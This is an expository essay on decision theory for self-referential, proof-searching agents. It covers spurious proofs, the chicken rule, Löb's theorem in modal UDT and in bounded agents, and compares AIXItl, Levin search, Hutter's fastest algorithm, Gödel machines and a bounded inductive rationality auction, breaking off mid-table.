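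In this example, action 1 pays $5 and any other action pays $10. The agent receives a proof from a separate program, the searcher, and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is the best one available, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it works the problem out for itself. This sounds safe, because a bad searcher can't get an invalid proof past the check. But suppose the searcher looks only for a proof of the following statement, which we call X:

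*If the agent takes action 1, it gets $5, and if it takes any other action, it gets at most $5.*

1. Suppose X is provable. The searcher then finds a proof and passes it on.
2. The agent checks the proof, finds it valid and takes action 1.
3. The first half of X is now true, because action 1 does pay $5. The second half is true as well, because the agent takes no other action and the premise is false.
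4. So if X is provable, X is true. This argument uses only the source code of the programs involved, so the proof system can carry it out.
5. By Löb's theorem, X is provable. The searcher finds the proof, and the agent takes the $5.

The proof in this example is valid and its conclusion is true. The agent's mistake is to treat "if I take another action, I get at most $5" as information about the other actions, when it is true only because the agent doesn't take them. Checking proofs therefore doesn't protect the agent from a searcher that chooses which proofs to send. A spurious proof can still lead the agent to the right choice, as this one would if the other actions paid $0.

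Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the difficulties an agent faces when it is part of the world it reasons about, uses a version of the $5 and $10 choice to explain why the mistake is so hard to correct. An agent that wrongly believes an action is bad avoids it, so it never sees the result that would correct this belief. The problem is worse with proofs, because avoiding the action makes the proved statement true. More thinking doesn't help, because the agent has made no logical error to discover.

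A common suggestion is to make the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do, which solves one problem for agents that calculate with probabilities. Such an agent evaluates an action by supposing that it takes the action, which means dividing by zero if the action has probability zero. With a little uncertainty the calculation gives an answer, but not necessarily a sensible one. In the survey's example, an agent is nearly certain to take the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It therefore judges going right to be terrible, because going right would mean it was damaged. If it always goes left for this reason, it has repeated the same kind of mistake. Deliberately trying each action now and then is more promising, but the agent must face similar choices often enough to learn from the results.

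### Why the agent has to play chicken

The chicken rule protects an agent from these failures by making it take any action that it can prove it won't take. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows that one simple family of agents can't get this protection without the rule, even though the rule can look like an arbitrary patch.

For each action, an agent of this kind goes through the possible payoffs in some order and records the first one for which PA proves "if I take this action, I get this payoff". It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. The universe is fair, and PA can prove each action's actual payoff.

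For each action, the agent writes down either the true payoff or the first payoff on the list. If PA proved a false payoff for an action, it could also prove that the agent doesn't take that action, as with Slepnev's agent. PA would then prove every payoff for that action, so the agent would write down the first one on the list.

Suppose action 1 pays $10 and action 2 pays $5. The agent's list for action 1 starts with $0, and its list for action 2 starts with $5. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, the agent writes down $0 for action 1. It writes down $5 for action 2 in any case, so it takes action 2 rather than action 1. This reasoning works inside PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1. The agent gets $5 instead of $10 only because it considered $0 first for action 1.

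The remedy is to start every list with an invented payoff higher than all the real ones. PA can prove that an action leads to this payoff only by proving that the agent doesn't take the action. If it did, the agent would take an action with that payoff next to it, contradicting a proof in PA. Since PA is sound, this never happens, and the agent writes down only true payoffs. If there is a highest real payoff, it can be the first entry instead.

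Benson-Tilsen also proves the converse. When payoffs can be arbitrarily high, no other order guarantees the best action in every such universe. If some list starts with an ordinary payoff, we can take the action whose list starts lowest and let another action pay more than the first entry on that list. By the same argument from Löb's theorem, the agent then refuses the action with that list, however much it actually pays. Modal UDT also looks for the best outcome first, so it doesn't need a separate chicken rule.

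The result covers only a narrow class of agents, and Benson-Tilsen isn't happy with the solution even for them. An agent that plays chicken deliberately limits what it can know about itself, and it might not keep the rule if it could edit its own source code. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities. The obvious analogue is to take any action that has probability zero, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical statements, this might only raise the action's probability from zero to an infinitesimal.

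In a fair universe, the agent could avoid spurious proofs more simply by asking what happens to *any* program that takes a given action, rather than what happens if it takes the action itself. PA can then prove the correct payoffs. Benson-Tilsen mentions this option but sets it aside, because the purpose of the theory is to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves and reason about what follows from their own choice.

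### The $10 that pays only if the agent might take it

Playing chicken ensures that PA never proves "I won't take this action", unless the agent gets the best outcome anyway. But it does this in a strange way. If an action is one that the agent doesn't really take, the agent may take it only at levels where PA "proves" that it won't. Anything the agent concludes about the action then comes from those levels. Fallenstein constructed a problem in which they give the wrong impression:

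- Action 1 pays $10, unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1. In that case it pays $0.
- Action 2 pays $5.

The formulas, from best to worst, are P₁ = a₁ ∧ ¬□¬a₁, P₂ = a₂ and P₃ = a₁ ∧ □¬a₁.

The exception never applies to an agent that takes action 1, because if it did, PA would have proved something false about the agent. Every agent that takes action 1 therefore gets $10, so action 1 is the better choice, but modal UDT with PA takes action 2.

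Fallenstein proves this with Löb's theorem. Let Y be the statement "if the agent takes action 1, it gets $0".

1. Suppose that PA proves Y and that the agent takes action 1.
2. The search can't get past the trivial proof that action 2 leads to $5. If the agent takes action 1, it must have found a proof that action 1 leads to $10 or to $5.
3. PA then proves two different payoffs for action 1, so it proves that the agent doesn't take action 1.
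4. In that case action 1 pays $0, which makes Y true.

PA can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves Y. Since PA is sound, Y is true, and taking action 1 would get modal UDT $0. But we have just seen that an agent that takes action 1 always gets $10, so modal UDT must take action 2.

A stronger proof system may or may not help, depending on which action the agent checks first:

| Level | With PA | With PA+1 | With PA+1, checking action 2 first |
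|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1, $0 | action 1, $0 | action 2, $5 |
| 1 | action 2, $5 | action 1, $10 | action 2, $5 |
| 2 | action 2, $5 | action 1, $10 | action 1, $0 |
| 3 and up | action 2, $5 | action 1, $10 | action 2, $5 |

In the usual order, PA+1 is enough. The agent takes action 1 at level 0, so from level 1 on, PA no longer proves that the agent doesn't take it, and action 1 pays $10 at every level relevant to PA+1. To defeat this version, we would need an analogous problem in which the universe searches for proofs in PA+1, and likewise for each higher system.

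If the agent checks action 2 first, it fails the original problem with every system on the ladder. The version with PA+n takes action 2 at levels 0 to n, so by the time it first tries action 1, at level n+1, PA "proves" that it doesn't take action 1, and action 1 pays $0. The agent can never again prove that action 1 leads to $10, so it takes the $5.

PA+1 proves that a program that always takes action 1 gets $10, so the matching guarantee fails here for PA+1 and everything above it. This is surprising because the problem is fair, since in reality the payoff depends only on the action. But the theorem requires provable fairness, and GL can't prove that this problem is fair. For example, suppose one program always takes action 1 and another takes action 1 exactly when PA is consistent. At level 1 both take action 1, but the first gets $10 and the second gets $0, because the second took action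 2 at level 0.

### A different agent or a different action?

The theorem compares modal UDT with other agents because this was easier to analyse than whether the *same* agent would have done better by acting otherwise. That question is hard to make precise because a deterministic program has only one possible output. Answering it means working out what would follow from something logically impossible, which Soares and Fallenstein call a counterpossible.

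Soares first tried applying modal UDT's search to other agents. For a program that could choose a payoff of 3, 2 or 1 but always chooses 1, the best choice is 3. But PA proves that the program chooses neither 3 nor 2, so it also proves that either choice would lead to the best outcome, and the search returns whichever it checks first.

The definition in *Third-person counterfactuals* avoids this by sometimes giving no answer. It accepts a provable implication only if PA can't rule out the action, so it gives no answer when PA proves that the agent never takes the action, as with the program that always chooses 1. It also gives no answer when the action goes with different outcomes at different levels, because PA then can't prove any single outcome.

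We can apply both standards, and Fallenstein's definition, to the problems on which modal UDT with PA does badly:

| Problem | Would another agent have done better? | Would this agent have done better by acting otherwise? | Answer by Fallenstein's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its evil problem | yes | no | no |
| LaVictoire's universe 2 | yes | no | none, for action 1 |
| Newcomb's problem with a proof search, default one box | yes, by $1,000,000 | yes, by $1,000 | none, for either action |
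| Fallenstein's $5 and $10 problem | yes, by $5 | yes, by $5 | no |

The judgements in the third column are informal but fairly clear. In universe 2, for example, modal UDT already takes the action that the universe rewards. Taking the other action wouldn't have helped, because what's missing is a proof that the agent takes action 2. Someone who cares only about the agent's choices therefore has nothing to object to, but someone deciding which agent to build does, because the constant program gets the good outcome.

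In the first three rows, Fallenstein's definition either agrees with the informal judgement or gives no answer. In the last row, it gives the wrong answer with no sign of the error, as it did for the earlier choice between $5 and $10. Fallenstein considers this worse than losing on an evil problem, where it is at least intuitively clear that a different action wouldn't have helped.

A comment on *Third-person counterfactuals* proposes a more flexible definition, in which an action would lead to an outcome if PA plus *some* true axiom proves the implication but doesn't prove that the agent refrains from the action. Fallenstein liked the idea and suggested a version of modal UDT that tries PA first and moves to PA+1 and beyond whenever PA gives no answer. The new definition may help when the original gives no answer, but it doesn't help with the $5 and $10 problem. Modal UDT with PA takes action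 1 only at level 0, where it pays $0. Adding an axiom that is true at level 0 doesn't change the answer, and adding one that is false there lets PA prove that the agent never takes action 1.

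## Does the guarantee survive a limit on computing time?

The first version of Fallenstein's optimality result was about an agent that considers only proofs up to a certain length and therefore needs no oracle. Easwaran, Soares and Fallenstein proved it when Easwaran visited MIRI in 2014. Fallenstein then published the simpler version in provability logic and promised a separate post about the original, which doesn't seem to have appeared. The original was a form of the existence theorem, since Christiano suggested the stronger statement about rivals only later. But the proof of the matching guarantee is simple enough that we can work out how a limit on proof length affects it.

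### The guarantee with short proofs

The agent works like modal UDT, except that it checks whether "if I take action i, I get outcome j" has a proof of at most L characters. Only finitely many texts are that short, so an ordinary program can check them all. The universe is also a program, and its payoff depends only on the agent's action.

Now suppose that k characters are enough to prove what some rival does and what it gets. To prove that the rival's action would lead to the same outcome for the agent, we need some more text:

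- a proof that the universe is fair;
- the source code of both programs, with a few lines that apply fairness to them;
- the number L, which occurs in the agent's source code and takes about log L digits to write.

If the rest of the proof takes c characters, not counting the number L, the agent finds the proof as long as L is at least k + c plus a small multiple of log L. For example, if k is 5,000 and c is 4,000, a cutoff L of 10,000 leaves 1,000 characters for writing a five-digit number several times. Log L grows much more slowly than L, so some cutoff is always large enough. The rest of the argument is unchanged. As before, the proof doesn't have to trace the agent's search, which could take longer than the age of the universe.

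The cutoff changes what PA can prove about evil problems. Suppose the universe runs the bounded agent and gives the best outcome to anyone who acts differently. The agent's search is finite, so a complete record of it proves what the agent does, and therefore which rivals win. This means PA can prove that a rival wins, which plain PA could not do in the modal version. But every such proof must be too long for the agent to use, because otherwise the agent would win a problem designed to make it lose. This fits Christiano's view that the loser on an evil problem has merely had too little time to think. An agent with a cutoff large enough to include the whole record would win, but the record may be exponentially longer than L.

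The number of texts also grows exponentially with the cutoff, so the agent is computable but too slow to be practical. Someone also still has to choose the cutoff. *A model of UDT without proof limits* describes an agent that sets its own. It first searches until it has found, for each action, a proof that the action leads to some payoff. If the longest of these proofs has length L, the agent then searches all proofs shorter than some much larger number, such as 10^L, for a proof that it won't take one of the actions. If it finds one, it plays chicken and takes that action. Otherwise it takes the action with the best payoff found.

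*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* explains that without the second search, the agent might stop at a spurious proof before reaching a serious one. The second search prevents this in the same way as the original chicken rule, if the true payoffs have reasonably short proofs. The agent still depends on the arbitrary choice of the function 10^L, and it searches forever if some action's payoff has no proof.

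### Löb's theorem for bounded agents

We might hope that a cutoff would at least get rid of the strange effects of Löb's theorem, since an agent that runs out of time can't wait for a proof about its own proofs. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, showed that the effects remain. Write □ₖX for "X has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "the agent with cutoff k cooperates". Suppose the proof system proves, for all k at once, that

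□_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

where f is a computable function that grows fast enough. Then there is some threshold above which the system proves p(k) for every k.

How fast f must grow depends on how much longer a proof becomes when the system verifies it in its own language. Let E(n) be the length needed to verify a proof of n characters. Then f(k) must outgrow E(C·log k) for every constant C. Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n for practical proof checkers. If so, any f that grows faster than log k is enough. The system must also write numbers compactly, for example in binary, and allow abbreviations.

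The proof follows the classical argument while keeping track of proof lengths. It uses a self-referential formula ψ(k), equivalent to □_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k), where g grows faster than log k but more slowly than f. The classical steps give a single proof that ψ(k) holds for all large k. This proof has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds only about log k characters. For large k the total is less than g(k), so the system can prove that ψ(k) has a proof within that limit, and p(k) follows.

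The theorem applies directly to a FairBot that cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent cooperates. For large k, two copies of this program cooperate. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and none at first gave the right answer with a valid argument. Most expected both searches to end without finding a proof.

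The two players don't have to be identical. A proof about an opponent may have to include the opponent's source code, so Critch lets the cutoff grow with the length of that code. Two players that cooperate whenever they find a proof within their cutoffs will cooperate with each other once both cutoffs are large enough. A player that also defects whenever it finds no proof, as FairBot does, can't be exploited. Critch (2019) published a journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*.

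The harmful effects of Löb's theorem also survive the limit. The earlier agent can take $10 (action 1) or $5 (action 2), and takes the $5 if it finds a proof that action 1 pays $0. Suppose it searches only proofs of up to k characters. "If I take action 1, I get $0" follows from "I take action 2" in a few lines, whose length grows only like log k. So if "I take action 2" has a proof slightly shorter than k characters, the agent finds a proof that action 1 pays $0 and takes action 2. That conditional is the premise of Critch's theorem, so the agent takes the $5 for every large enough k. With a very small k, it would find no such proof and take the $10. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch concludes that "infinite computational resources are not to blame for the weirdness".

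### When the misleading proof is the shorter one

If an agent has proofs of two different consequences of the same action, it might seem reasonable to trust the shorter proof. Scott Garrabrant, another MIRI researcher, informally conjectured something similar. Suppose PA proves that φ implies ψ, and either doesn't prove that φ implies not-ψ or needs a much longer proof to do so. Then, according to the conjecture, ψ is what would really happen if φ were true.

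Sam Eisenstat refuted the conjecture in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. The universe is the earlier one in which action 1 pays $10 only if PA is consistent. The agent is a simplified modal UDT, which takes action 1 if PA proves that this leads to $10, and otherwise takes action 2 for $5. We saw from the world levels that PA proves "if I take action 1, I get $0" about modal UDT here. Eisenstat reaches the same result for the simpler agent by an argument whose length we can measure:

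1. Suppose the agent takes action 1 and doesn't get $0. Then PA is consistent.
2. The agent takes action 1 only if its search succeeded, so PA proves that action 1 leads to $10.
3. PA can verify that the search succeeded, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1, and hence that it gets $10.
4. The agent gets $10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem PA is then inconsistent, which contradicts step 1.

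So the agent gets $0 if it takes action 1, and PA doesn't prove the opposite. The conjecture then implies that action 1 would have paid $0, but it pays $10.

If the agent searches only proofs of up to n characters, the argument still works, and its length grows only like log n. This time PA also proves that action 1 leads to $10. Because the search is finite, PA proves that the agent takes action 2, and from this it can prove any statement about what happens if the agent takes action 1. But the proof that action 1 leads to $10 must be longer than n characters, since otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1. The misleading proof can therefore be shorter than this one by as large a margin as we like.

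Eisenstat blames step 2, which reasons backwards from the action to the search that caused it. In a causal diagram, we imagine a different action by cutting the links between the action and its causes and following only its effects. Eisenstat writes that logic doesn't yet have a good equivalent of this. A longer search doesn't help this agent, but PA+1 does, as it did for modal UDT.

### AIXItl, which follows the highest justified claim

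Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, had already designed a computable agent with a similar guarantee. It is a limited form of AIXI, his mathematical model of an ideal agent in an unknown environment. In each cycle, AIXI chooses an action and then receives an observation and a reward. To choose the action, it considers every program that could be the environment and is consistent with what has happened so far, and gives a program of n bits the weight 2^−n. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward up to some future cycle, called the horizon.

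No program can do this, and approximating AIXI is also difficult. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) describes AIXI as asymptotically computable, meaning that a program could produce guesses that eventually settle on the right action, although nobody could tell when they had. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) shows that even this is impossible in general, partly because two actions may have exactly the same value. A program can approximate an agent in this way if the agent only has to come within a small margin of the best value.

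Hutter first tried to make the agent practical by considering only environment programs below a certain length and running time. The resulting agent does as well as agents that know the environment but plan by brute force, and it takes 2^l times as long, where l is the limit on length. He rejected this approach because brute-force planners are weak rivals. In chess, for example, a program that examines every line of play within a reasonable time plays very badly.

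AIXItl instead limits the length and running time of *agent* programs. In each cycle, such a program outputs a proposed action and a number w, its estimate of the reward it would collect from now until the horizon. A program could be chosen because its w is too high, so AIXItl accepts only programs with a proof that w never exceeds the reward they would collect.

Let V be the expected reward from following program p from the current cycle to the horizon. V is the sum, over all environment programs that agree with the history, of the reward p would collect in each one times 2^−(length of the environment program). Program p is a *valid approximation* if w ≤ V in every cycle and after every possible history.

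V is uncomputable, but a program can still claim a value that provably does not exceed it. Rewards are never negative in this model, so a program that adds up rewards from only a few environments will underestimate V. A program can also search for a proof of its claim in each cycle and claim 0 if it finds none. It is then easy to prove that the program is a valid approximation, because its code contains the check.

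AIXItl has three limits: l for the length of a program, t for its running time per cycle, and lₚ for the length of a proof. It works like this:

1. Go through all binary strings of length lₚ and pick out those that prove some program to be a valid approximation. Keep these programs.
2. Discard every program longer than l.
3. In each cycle, run each remaining program for at most t steps. If a program doesn't finish, set its claim to 0.
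4. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest claim, observe the result, and return to step 3.

Hutter proves that AIXItl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any program within the three limits, meaning that after every history, the claim AIXItl acts on is at least as high as the other program's. The setup takes O(lₚ²·2^lₚ) steps, because there are 2^lₚ strings and checking each takes time proportional to lₚ². Each cycle then takes O(2^l·t) steps.

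These numbers grow quickly as l increases. If l is 3, there are 8 binary strings of length 3, or 14 counting the shorter ones. If l is 10, there are 1,024 strings of length 10, or 2,046 counting the shorter ones. With l = 20 and t = 1,000, a cycle takes about a billion steps, which is one second on a machine that performs a billion steps per second. With l = 80, enough for ten characters of ordinary text, running every program for a single step would take the same machine 38 million years.

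The setup usually takes even longer, since a proof about a program has to be longer than the program. With proofs limited to lₚ = 50 bits, it would take about 90 years, ignoring constant factors. But 50 bits is only about six characters, which is too short to state that a program is a valid approximation, let alone prove it.

### Claims and actual rewards

If AIXItl makes only one decision, its guarantee closely resembles the matching guarantee. The winning claim is at least as high as any rival's, and AIXItl's expected reward is at least as high as the winning claim. So AIXItl does at least as well as any rival can prove it will do itself. AIXItl can also deal with chance, because the claims concern expected rewards. Soares and Fallenstein consider dealing with chance a weakness of proof-based UDT, which needs a proof that an action leads to one particular outcome.

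Over several cycles, the theorem guarantees less than it seems to. Suppose one program invests now to collect 100 in the next cycle. It claims 100 now but 0 in the next cycle, which is allowed because a program's claim may be too low. A second program can collect 10 in the next cycle and claims 10. AIXItl follows the first program, then switches to the second and gets 10. AIXItl's claim was at least as high as the first program's in both cycles, as the theorem requires, but AIXItl would have collected 100 if it had kept following the first program. A similar program that also claims 100 in the next cycle would prevent this, but only if that program and its proof fit within the limits.

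Hutter recognises a related difficulty. A program that takes over has to continue a strategy that another program started, like a chess player who sits down in the middle of someone else's game. He expects little trouble when the environment consists of loosely connected episodes, so that a new program can take over between games. He also mentions two other kinds of good program that AIXItl may miss:

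- A program may choose well but need too long to justify its choices with a high claim. Hutter doubts that, beyond a certain level of complexity, producing good actions can be completely separate from justifying them. But he admits that the justification may be hard to turn into an estimate of reward.
- A program may never overrate itself although no proof of this exists, or only one longer than lₚ.

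Spurious proofs are not a problem for AIXItl, however, because its proofs are about what other programs would collect, and Hutter models the environment as a separate program that receives only actions. We can therefore calculate what any program would collect, whether or not AIXItl follows it, without assuming anything false about AIXItl's own choice.

The disadvantage shows up in Newcomb's problem. The environment may contain a copy of AIXItl that fills the boxes, but AIXItl doesn't connect the copy's choice with its own in its calculation. So it favours taking both boxes, as causal decision theory does, while modal UDT takes one.

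### Removing the limit on program length

Katayama's *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) removes the length limit and the proof search. Its agent, UCAI, considers infinitely many possible environments, as AIXI does, but describes them in a language in which every program finishes, such as a typed lambda calculus. UCAI calculates the value of each action digit by digit. Longer environment programs have smaller weights, so they usually affect only later digits, and UCAI can stop once it has enough digits to determine which action is better.

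If two actions have exactly the same value, this comparison never ends. Katayama avoids such ties by changing the weights slightly at random, for example by at most one part in 2^64. UCAI then reaches a decision with probability 1. If it must act by a deadline, it can choose using the digits it has calculated so far.

Katayama calls UCAI more powerful than AIXItl because he describes AIXItl as limiting the length and running time of *environment* programs. Hutter rejected that version. The AIXItl in his theorem limits agent programs and still evaluates them against all possible environments, so Katayama's comparison doesn't show that UCAI does better. UCAI has no fixed limit on computing time per cycle, and Katayama doesn't prove that it matches other agents with the same resources. UCAI avoids proofs because it is restricted to certain kinds of environment. For those, it calculates values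 that AIXItl can only bound from below.

### Levin search and the fastest algorithm

AIXItl runs all its candidates and picks the best, an idea that goes back to Leonid Levin's universal search of 1973. Levin's method solves problems whose answers are quick to check, such as finding the factors of a number. It runs all programs in parallel and gives each n-bit program a fraction 2^−n of the computing time. It checks each answer a program produces and stops at the first correct one.

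If some n-bit program finds the answer, Levin search finds an answer in at most 2^n times the time that program needs, including the time for checking. For a 20-bit program, the factor is about a million. Nobody has to prove anything about the programs, because a wrong answer fails the check.

A simpler version numbers the programs and runs them in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4 and so on. Program 1 gets every second step, program 2 gets every second step of those left over, and so on. The factor for program number k is about 2^k. The simple version is still slower than the more efficient version only by a constant factor, though a large one, because the more efficient version is itself a program on the list and the simple version runs it too.

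Many problems have no quick way to check an answer. To see whether a program has multiplied two matrices correctly, for example, we might have to multiply them ourselves. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaces checking each answer with a proof about the program. His method starts with any program that solves the problem, however slow, and looks for faster programs that provably give the same results. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes the main idea as searching through all proofs instead of all programs.

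Three processes run side by side:

- The proof search gets 10% of the computing time. It goes through all proofs and lists every program that provably gives the right results within some provable time limit.
- Another 10% goes to working out these time limits for the input at hand, so that the method knows which listed program is currently the fastest.
- The remaining 80% goes to running that program, first for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, switching whenever a faster one turns up.

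Suppose a program p is provably correct and has a provable time limit T on the given input. The method needs at most 5·T, plus a constant times the time needed to calculate T, plus another constant. The factor is 5 because the doubling runs add up to at most 4·T steps and get 80% of the computing time, so they take at most 4·T/0.8 = 5·T. Nobody needs to know p beforehand. If a much faster way to multiply matrices exists, with a proof that it works, this method already multiplies large enough matrices almost as fast.

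The guarantee covers only programs with such proofs, just as the matching guarantee covers only rivals with provable results. The restriction is essential here too, because Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program. For every program that solves such a problem, there is a much faster one. Hutter's method avoids this difficulty by ignoring programs without proofs.

The constants make the method impractical. The last constant is about 40·2^(n+1)·n² for a proof of n bits, or about 10^36 steps for a proof of 100 bits. Hutter calls his paper a warning against judging algorithms without looking at their constants. He suggests that better theorem provers could reduce the constants, and mentions special proof formats that can be checked exponentially faster.

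The method can't be one of its own candidates, because the proof system can't prove that the method always gives the right results. Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter that such a proof would amount to the system proving its own consistency. Hutter's correctness proof therefore has to come from outside the system, like the proof that modal UDT does at least as well as its rivals.

### Gödel machines

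Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, from 2003, uses proof search to decide when to rewrite its own program. It starts with any problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the current software, what the designer knows about the environment, and a measure of success called utility. The second program looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the software as it is. When the machine finds one, it makes the rewrite, which may change any part of the software, including the proof search.

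Schmidhuber's optimality theorem is that, if the axioms are right, each such rewrite is better than waiting for another one. Leaving the program as it is means continuing the search, so the value of waiting includes every rewrite the search might find later. A rewrite that blocked much better improvements would therefore fail the test.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. The machine may run its original program forever, either because no improvement has a proof or because the search takes too long. It also misses real improvements that are unprovable, and the Löbian obstacle makes more of them unprovable.

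### What each method has to prove

| Method | What needs a proof | About whom | Cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal UDT | Action and outcome on a fair problem | A rival | Oracle for provability | An outcome at least as good |
| Modal UDT with cutoff L | The same, in somewhat fewer than L characters | A rival | Exponential in L | An outcome at least as good |
| AIXItl | It never overrates its expected reward | Each agent program within the limits | Setup O(lₚ²·2^lₚ), then O(2^l·t) per cycle | A claim at least as high in every cycle |
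| Levin search | Nothing, but answers must be quick to check | Nobody | Up to 2^n times the time of an n-bit program | A correct answer, if some program finds one |
| Hutter's fastest algorithm | Correct results and a time limit T | Each faster program | 5·T plus huge additive terms | Correct results within that time |
| Gödel machine | A rewrite is better than searching on | The machine itself | No general limit on search time | Each rewrite beats waiting |

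Both versions of modal UDT also have to prove what follows from their own actions, so spurious proofs can affect them. In every row with a guarantee against other programs, the number of candidates or proofs grows exponentially with their length. The methods are nearly optimal asymptotically, but none of them would finish a realistic task in time.

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian object to this kind of optimality because a chess program that always finds the right move is of little use if it takes 10^50 times too long. They instead ask which program performs best on a given machine in a given environment, taking into account the time it spends thinking. They call such a program *bounded-optimal* and show how to construct one for simple machines, using an automated mail-sorting facility as an example.

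This standard can be met even on evil problems. In the universe that punishes modal UDT, the bounded-optimal program may be the one that always takes action 2. But the designer has to know the environment well enough to find that program, whereas modal UDT and AIXItl are single designs meant for many problems. Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker, asymptotic standard, which allows the program a machine that is faster by a constant factor. They construct programs that meet this weaker standard under any time pressure, even if the designer doesn't know the deadline in advance.

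## Can a record of kept promises replace a proof?

People rarely prove that a plan will work before adopting it. They follow an adviser whose earlier advice turned out well, and they stop listening to one who promises too much. Modal UDT, AIXItl and the Gödel machine all require a proof, and some of MIRI's critics thought this was a poor model of any agent someone might actually build.

### The objection from real reasoners

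Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, collected such criticism in 2016, when it was deciding how much money to give MIRI. Four technical advisers and eight outside reviewers, mostly computer science professors, assessed a selection of recent MIRI papers. None of these was about modal UDT, but they belonged to the same research programme. Open Philanthropy came away with the impression that MIRI had made limited progress. It also thought, more tentatively, that the programme had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research it might support. It recommended a grant of $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years that it had considered. (According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), a further $3,750,000 over three years followed.)

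Soares (2016) quotes and answers the reviewers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. One adviser expected real agents to be "heuristic reasoners, which use logic when useful", rather than to reason fundamentally by proving theorems. Another suspected that the difficulties with self-trust disappear for agents that reason with probabilities and judge their own reliability by the kind of evidence people use.

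Soares agreed with most of the second point. He wrote that practical AI systems would almost certainly not be logic-based, and that MIRI used logic because it is the main tool mathematicians have for handling claims like "this program outputs 7". But he didn't think heuristics would remove the problem, because a heuristic that approximates an unworkable method probably won't work well either, and because diagonalisation, the kind of self-reference behind evil problems, isn't specific to agents that use logic. A later theory about agents that prove nothing lets us check both sides of this argument.

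### Hypotheses that make promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that faces a new decision problem in every round. The agent picks one of finitely many options, states an estimate of its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory never assigns a reward to the options the agent didn't pick, so it avoids the problem of spurious proofs.

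The agent takes advice from hypotheses. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The hypotheses can be all the programs that run within some time limit, for example, so any rival that fast can serve as one. Let eₜ be the agent's estimate in round t, hₜ the hypothesis's promise and rₜ the reward. The agent *rejects* a hypothesis in a round if hₜ > eₜ, so that the hypothesis promises more than the agent expects. Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) if it meets two conditions:

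1. It doesn't overestimate in the long run. As the number of rounds grows, the average of eₜ − rₜ eventually stays below any positive number we choose.
2. It has a reason for every rejection it keeps repeating. If it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, there must be a set of test rounds, in which it took the option the hypothesis recommended, with a sum of rₜ − hₜ that falls without limit over the rounds of rejection.

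The sum in the second condition is the hypothesis's record. If a hypothesis always keeps its promises, its record never drops below zero, so the agent may reject it only finitely many times.

Suppose that in every round the agent can either take a sure amount x, which varies, or bet on a remote binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and otherwise 0. The first condition alone allows almost any behavior, such as always betting while alternating between estimates of 0 and 1. Now add a hypothesis that recommends the sure amount and promises exactly x. The payoff always matches the promise, so from some round on the agent's estimate is at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 1/2. If the agent can't predict the digits, tests of this hypothesis pay 1/2 on average, which is more than promised, so its record rises and the agent's estimate must also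 be at least 1/2 in the limit. By the first condition, the agent must then earn the larger of x and 1/2 on average. It can do this only by betting when x is below 1/2 and taking x when it is above, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

Total earnings are a poor way to compare hypotheses, because they depend partly on when each hypothesis is tested. Suppose the options are all sure amounts, and the agent happens to test the rule "take the largest" only when every amount is small. A worse rule, tested when the amounts are large, will then earn more, and an agent that simply followed the highest earner would choose it. Promises correct for this, because "take the largest" promises little when there is little to win.

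### An auction between two hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has some wealth, which starts at 0:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less.
2. The agent takes the option recommended by the highest bidder and adopts the bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
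4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance.

Each hypothesis's allowances must add up to infinity, so that a hypothesis that has lost everything gets another chance. But the average total allowance per round must approach zero. With two hypotheses, we can give each 1/n in round n.

Suppose one option always yields 0.5 and the other always yields 0. The accurate hypothesis recommends the first option and promises 0.5, while the inflated hypothesis recommends the second and promises 0.9. Ties go to the inflated hypothesis.

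| Round | Honest bid | Boastful hypothesis's wealth | Boastful bid | Winner | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | boastful | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 | boastful | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | boastful | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | honest | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.58 | boastful | 0 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | honest | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | honest | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | boastful | 0 |

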